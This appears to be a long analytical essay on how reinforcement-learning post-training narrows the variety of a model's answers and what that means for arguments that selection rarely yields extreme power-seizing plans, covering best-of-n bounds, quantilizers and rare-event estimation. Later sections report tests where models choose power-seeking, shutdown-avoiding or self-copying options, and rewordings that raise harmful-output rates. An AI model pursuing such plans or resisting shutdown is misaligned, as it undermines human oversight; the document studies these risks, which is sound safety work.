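Reinforcement learning's effect on coverage may depend on the training that precedes it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied different kinds of post-training to versions saved during pre-training. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised both the success rate with one draw and coverage at 32 draws. When it followed supervised fine-tuning, the success rate with one draw rose but coverage fell slightly.

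They conclude that the narrowing comes largely from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning had greatly raised coverage at 32 draws, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. After at least about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the direct route and the two-stage route reached similar coverage. Fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per problem, without reinforcement learning, gave better coverage than either.

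Yuan and colleagues and Zhou also started reinforcement learning directly from base models, and both found that coverage shrank, so it can shrink without earlier fine-tuning. A more likely explanation for the differing results is how much the base model could already solve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B covered 92.6% of the MATH-500 problems in 32 draws before any post-training, so its coverage had a lot of room to fall. The least-trained version in Bansal and colleagues' experiment solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, so almost any improvement would have raised its coverage at 32 draws. Their test would not detect a crossing of the coverage curves at several hundred draws.

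### One problem, many correct answers

Coverage can stay perfect while a model stops producing most of the correct answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) measures this loss with a benchmark of problems that have several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. A verifier checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. The paper then calculates the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ.

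Training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three RLVR algorithms on five kinds of task made its correct answers less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations. The largest change was in Python programming, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after, depending on the algorithm.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight answers to each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings. With 512 draws per problem, the number of different solutions levelled off far below the known total on several kinds of task. Each Python problem had several hundred known solutions, but 512 draws produced only one to four of them. A solution that never appears in 512 draws probably has less than about a 0.6% chance of appearing in any one draw, but it could still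 appear in a larger batch. d'Aliberti and colleagues had no base version of GPT-5.6 Sol to compare, so their results show repetition but not its cause.

As in the search for the northernmost city, this loss can matter a great deal if a scorer ranks the valid answers, for example by cost, because the model may have almost stopped producing the cheapest one.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also found a way to prevent much of the loss. Whenever training produced a new correct solution, they stored one copy and kept training on all the stored solutions equally. Averaged over the five tasks, this improved both the variety of correct answers and the share of problems solved in eight draws, across three model sizes. It can preserve only solutions that the model has produced at least once during training.

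### Proofs of long-open problems

By November 2026, post-trained systems had produced machine-checked proofs of famous open problems, so post-training clearly doesn't confine AI systems to problems that people have already solved. The Riemann Hypothesis had been open since 1859. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified a proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with Anthropic's Claude. Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports a Lean-certified proof of a long-standing conjecture in quantum computing theory.

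Neither proof, however, tests repeated draws at one prompt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a research system found the other proof on the third day of a run. When a person steers the work or a system runs for days, earlier results can become part of later prompts, and each step then samples from a new distribution. Testing the two hypotheses would require putting the corresponding base model through the same process, but it would probably struggle to follow the instructions long before the variety of its outputs mattered.

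Making a model more reliable can itself extend its reach on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. The model then produces a complete proof about once in 10^30 draws. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it produces one about once in 170 draws. This doesn't expand the model's support in the strict sense, because the base model always had some probability of writing the proof, but finding it would have taken too many draws to be practical.

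### Which hypothesis holds after which training

For long RLVR training of a base model that can already solve most of the problems with enough draws, the evidence supports the limits hypothesis. Yuan and colleagues found many well-supported losses and few well-supported gains, which agrees with the crossing curves of Yue and colleagues. The moves hypothesis predicts many confirmed gains alongside many losses, and none of these studies found that pattern. Yang's comparison of one-sided results came closest, but almost none of the gains checked there were confirmed.

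The shrinkage depends on the training method. Zhou's anchoring avoided much of it, and so did a method by Yuan and colleagues that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes in eight draws. At 256 draws, Yuan and colleagues' method had at least as much coverage as the base model on all four test sets, but the gain was under half a percentage point on three of them.

Another option is to train directly for the best of several draws. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, build on a method that credits each draw only for how far it exceeds the best of K − 1 others, so a second copy of a correct answer adds nothing. Their version raised coverage at 256 draws by 5.2% over an earlier method with the same goal, but this comparison doesn't show whether the trained model can still solve everything the base model could.

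Training with outside help can produce expansion. Cai and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a few solutions from a teacher model, chosen for problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 draws. After three rounds with about 20 such problems each, average coverage at 256 draws was 9.8 percentage points above that of the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues also selected the reinforcement learning problems by difficulty, so the teacher's solutions may not account for the whole gain. But Yang found a reach of at most 1.8 points in two models trained with hints or partial solutions in their prompts.

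Even where the limits hypothesis holds, the trained model loses far less reach than the amount of repetition might suggest. In Yuan and colleagues' count, it still solved 79% of the problems the base model had solved. Their coverage figures for REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, can also be roughly converted into base-model draws. The last column gives these estimates, interpolated from the base model's published results.

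| Problem set | Coverage after training, 256 draws | Base-model draws with the same coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | about 25 |
| OlympiadBench | 68.7% | about 45 |
| MinervaMath | 72.4% | about 63 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 50.0% | about 200 |

On MATH-500, one draw from the trained model is equivalent to about two from the base model, but 256 draws from the trained model are equivalent to only about 25 from the base model. These are averages, and the equivalence varies between problems. Even thousands of draws from the trained model may not be enough to solve some of the 152 lost problems.

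## What repetition implies for arguments about rare, extreme plans

For someone searching for a proof, an output type that a model has almost stopped producing is a loss. If the type is a plan for seizing power, its absence is good news. Repetition can therefore look reassuring, and the argument for that view has four steps:

1. A model trained on human text rarely proposes an extreme plan, such as one for seizing power.
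2. Choosing among n draws raises the chance of any kind of plan at most n-fold.
3. Post-trained models repeat themselves, so n draws contain only a few kinds of plan.
4. Selecting from many draws therefore seldom produces an extreme plan.

The first premise may be true, and the n-fold limit is true, but only for one round of selection from one distribution. The weakest part of the argument is the inference from repetition to the conclusion, because a model can become more repetitive while extreme plans become more likely.

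### The n-fold limit

Let p be the probability that a single draw is an extreme plan. The winner can be extreme only if at least one of the draws is, so

P(winner is extreme) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np.

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of n events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If p is one in a billion, the chance that best-of-1,000 returns an extreme plan is at most one in a million, however the scorer ranks the samples.

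The same limit applies to each output. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) expresses an output's best-of-n probability as its single-draw probability times two factors. The first is at most 1 and shrinks quickly with n for low-scoring outputs. The second is between 1 and n, so best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw.

The scorer determines how close the result comes to the limit. If extreme plans score highest, the probability of selecting one is almost n times p, as long as np is small. If they score lowest, best-of-n selects one only when all n draws are extreme, which has probability p^n.

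### Quantilizers

A safety proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies on the same kind of limit. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by their estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from using a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most 10 times that from using the trusted distribution itself, because the quantilizer makes each action in the top tenth ten times as likely and never picks the others.

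A quantilizer with q = 1/n can raise any action's probability at most n-fold, the same limit as best-of-n, but it selects slightly better. For n = 1,000, the average quantile of its selections is 0.9995, compared with 0.999 for best-of-n. This fits a theorem of Taylor's, which Ryan Carey (2019) restates in *When to use quantilization*, that quantilizing achieves the most estimated value for a given limit on this increase in probability.

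The guarantee assumes that the estimate can leave out harms but not benefits. If ordinary actions can also have large hidden benefits, Carey notes, a quantilizer may do arbitrarily badly, and only imitating the trusted distribution is safe. The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If extreme plans make up a millionth of it but each does a billion times the harm of an ordinary mistake, limiting the increase in their probability to a thousandfold still leaves a very large expected harm.

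Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) discusses building a quantilizer from a language model by prompting it to describe how a good person would do a task, sampling 1/q times and keeping the best answer. Jermyn concludes that this brings little safety advantage, because whatever makes the method more powerful than the model alone also makes it more dangerous. The rare outputs might describe what an unusually capable person would do, or they might come from the model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be such a person.

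Jermyn also thinks that best-of-n gains little for the computation it uses. Picking the best of a thousand answers selects about as strongly as keeping the better half ten times in a row, but it takes a thousand times as much computation as producing one answer, so a larger model would probably be a better use of that computation. This supports the view that best-of-n is a weak way to reach extreme plans, but it doesn't show that other methods are weak too.

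### Which distribution the limit applies to

In the n-fold limit, p is the plan's probability for the model and prompt in use. This can be very different from its probability in human text in general, which is what the first premise is about.

A prompt alone can greatly raise the probability of a rare plan. If a prompt x makes up a share P(x) of human text, then a perfect model of that text gives a continuation y a probability of at most P(y)/P(x), where P(y) is the share of all text that contains y. A prompt that accounts for one text in a trillion can therefore raise the probability by a factor of up to a trillion. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) makes this point by treating a prompted model as a quantilizer whose q is the likelihood that a human would write the prompt, which makes any guarantee very weak. Most prompts have nothing to do with seizing power and would raise the probability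 of a plan to do so by far less than this limit, but a request for a strategy to dominate a market might raise it considerably.

Post-training can also change the probability, without an n-fold limit. Sessa and colleagues show that the best-of-n distribution is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, when the penalty strength is 1/(n − 1) and the reward is a particular function of how highly an output ranks. With that reward, a penalty strength of 0.001 corresponds to best-of-1,001. A model trained this way has been through one round of selection before the user draws any samples.

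### Several rounds of selection

Each round of best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by up to n, so k rounds can multiply it by up to n^k. For example, two rounds select the best of n winners, each from its own batch of n, which is the best of all n² draws.

Without training, this takes n² draws. Sessa and colleagues avoid drawing that many samples by training a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, then repeating the process with the new model. Thirty rounds with n = 2 correspond to choosing the best of about a billion draws. If the imitation were perfect and a one-in-a-billion plan scored highest throughout, a single draw from the final model would have about a 66% chance of producing that plan. Real imitation is imperfect, and a plan that never appears during training can't be selected.

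Selection can also compound across the steps of a single plan. Suppose an extreme plan has three steps, each with a 1% probability given the steps before it, and the scorer prefers the extreme option at every step.

| Method | Draws | Chance of the extreme plan |
|---|---|---|
| One complete plan | 1 | 0.0001% |
| Best of 300 complete plans | 300 | 0.03% |
| Best of 100 at each step | 300 | 25% |

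With the same number of draws, selecting at every step makes the chance about 850 times as high. Agents that choose an action, see the result and choose again are closer to the last row. But the assumption about the scorer is strong, because the early steps of an extreme plan may not look better than the alternatives.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Vanessa Kosoy (2018) extends the method to sequences of decisions, but has to assume that costs are independent. A commenter on Jermyn's post suggests training a model on its own outputs, so that the standard of ordinary good work it learns improves gradually. Jermyn replies that this is somewhat better than asking directly for superhuman work, but that a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

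### Repetition doesn't show which plans became rare

Consider a base model and two made-up post-trained versions of it, one trained to avoid extreme plans and the other to achieve goals by any effective means.

| Model | Most common plan | Extreme plan | Chance that 1,000 draws include the extreme plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | one in a million | 0.1% |
| Trained to avoid extreme plans | 90% | one in a billion | 0.0001% |
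| Trained to achieve goals | 90% | one in 10,000 | 9.5% |

Each post-trained model gives its most common plan about 900 times in 1,000, and measures such as the effective number of types could be nearly equal for the two models. But for finding the extreme plan, 1,000 draws from one model are equivalent to one draw from the base model, while 1,000 draws from the other are equivalent to about 100,000. The most common plan could even be the extreme one, in which case a single draw would usually produce it. The studies of checkable problems likewise found that some rare answers became rarer and others became common.

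Developers train models to avoid harmful outputs, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as pushing undesirable responses into the tail of the distribution, where large-scale use can still produce them. If the training has made extreme plans rare enough for a given prompt, the conclusion of the four-step argument holds for that prompt. But it holds because the training targeted those plans, and a model could avoid them just as well while giving varied answers to everything else.

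Judging by two models, variety on harmless prompts is a poor guide to the rate of harmful outputs. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most varied answers on NoveltyBench, and Phi-4 gave the most varied answers in the table of one-word answers. With 10,000 draws per harmful request, Angell and colleagues got at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.2-1B on 99.5% of the requests, but from Phi-4 on only 27.1%. Two models can't establish a general pattern, but Phi-4 shows that a model with varied answers can have a low rate of harmful outputs.

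### Many prompts instead of many draws

A model in public use receives billions of different prompts, and sampling one of them repeatedly reveals little about the worst ones. Suppose 999 prompts in 1,000 have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing an extreme plan, and the remaining one has a 1% chance. Someone who picks one prompt at random and samples it a million times has only about a 0.2% chance of seeing an extreme plan, while someone who samples a million random prompts once each has a chance above 99.99%. Both methods produce about ten extreme plans on average, but with the first method nearly all of them come from the rare cases where the chosen prompt is one with a 1% chance.

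The n-fold limit still holds here if p is the average over prompts. That average is about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the probability for a typical prompt.

Jones and colleagues forecast this kind of risk from small tests. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled output shows a given behaviour. Even when no test output shows the behaviour, these probabilities can differ greatly between prompts, and the largest ones help predict the still larger ones in a bigger set of prompts.

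Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For a broad class of distributions, extreme value theory implies that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Along this line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. If the cutoff for the top 1% of prompts is a probability of one in a million and the cutoff for the top 0.1% is one in 10,000, the factor is 2/3. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

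They tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

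A second test is closer to extreme plans. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it two-option questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. They note that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts. A model that would never generate a plan itself may still pick it from a list, so the result is better evidence of what models choose than of what they propose.

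The forecasts also assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones. That assumption would fail if attackers adapted or users found new uses for a model.

To estimate elicitation probabilities, Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations so that harmful outputs became common. They then weighted each output by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. The weighted estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws.

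They used the method to compare 309 harmful requests with 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but the worst rewording raised it to 19%. A thousand draws on the original wording would have a 0.1% chance of including a harmful answer, while four draws on the rewording would have a 57% chance. The highest of 25 estimates is probably somewhat too high, but direct sampling from such rewordings also produced harmful outputs much sooner.

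They also report accurate forecasts of worst-case risk on new requests. That test was fairly easy because they divided the rewordings at random, so many of the "new" requests were rewordings of ones already measured. In a related approach, Eshra and colleagues defined a distribution over prompts and searched it in stages for increasingly severe behaviour. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated the probability of outputs that waste very large amounts of computation, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

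### Probabilities too small to sample

A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion needs about three billion draws to have a 95% chance of appearing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies how to estimate such probabilities without seeing the behaviour. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes experiments on small models with one, two or four layers. The models always output their most likely token, so all the randomness was in the input. The task was to estimate how often random inputs would produce a given token, where the true rate was between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

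Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero. One family of methods searched for inputs that produce the token and corrected the estimate for having searched. The other recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two parts and recombined the parts as if they were independent, which turned 65,000 recorded activations into about four billion artificial ones. Searching gave better estimates, but ARC is more interested in methods based on activations because in some cases finding an example is practically impossible even though its probability is easy to estimate.

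Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out a weakness in the comparison. ARC had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without that adjustment, searching often found no examples and so gave an estimate of zero.

Their own method works on activations in stages. If a tenth of the remaining cases pass each of nine increasingly strict thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a billion, but each stage only needs to find cases that occur one time in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method was more accurate than ARC's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted far more, ARC's method could do better because it tends to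 overestimate.

These methods are still far from estimating the probability of an extreme plan, because a plan runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens and researchers would need a reliable test for whether a text contains an extreme one.

### What the scorer adds

The n-fold limit holds for any scorer, but some scorers come closer to it than others. A scorer that looks safe in small comparisons can still select extreme plans when n is large.

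Suppose one plan in 1,000 is extreme. Scores for ordinary plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for extreme plans have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. A randomly chosen ordinary plan then scores higher than a randomly chosen extreme plan about two times out of three.

| Draws | Chance that the winner is extreme |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% |
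| 1,000,000 | about 80% |

Yano and colleagues analysed the same race between correct and incorrect answers, and here extreme plans take the place of the incorrect answers. They also show that the change from one draw to two depends only on which group wins more direct comparisons, so tests that compare outputs in pairs could miss the problem.

Scores do go wrong this way in practice. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model and used a reward model to choose among them. They then tried a second scorer, which measures how typical an answer is. This scorer is a network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on the Llama model's ordinary answers to GSM8K questions. When its predictions are poor, the answer is probably unusual and loses points.

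| Scorer | GSM8K: best n | GSM8K: 512 draws | BIG-Bench Hard: best n | BIG-Bench Hard: 512 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Typicality alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model ended up choosing wrong answers almost every time. Ignoring it and taking the most typical answer worked far better, even though the typicality scorer was trained only on GSM8K.

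A scorer like this penalises every rare type of answer. It could make an extreme plan less likely than in a single draw, which the n-fold limit alone does not guarantee. It would also reject an unusual but excellent plan. What counts as typical depends on the training answers, so if the model already often proposes extreme plans, the scorer will not penalise them.

Other methods limit the strength of selection instead. The method in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) behaves like best-of-n until n reaches roughly a chosen value, after which more draws don't make selection stronger. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found that a similar, cautious rule avoided the decline at up to 1,024 draws but stopped improving early. They recommend selecting aggressively on prompts where high scores are rare and cautiously where they are common.

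Selecting aggressively because high scores are rare may be good advice for mathematics questions, but it could be dangerous for plans. Hsu and colleagues assume that the true quality of an answer lies within a fixed range, which limits the damage one bad choice can do. Aggressive selection is the wrong response if the rare high-scoring output is a plan for seizing power.
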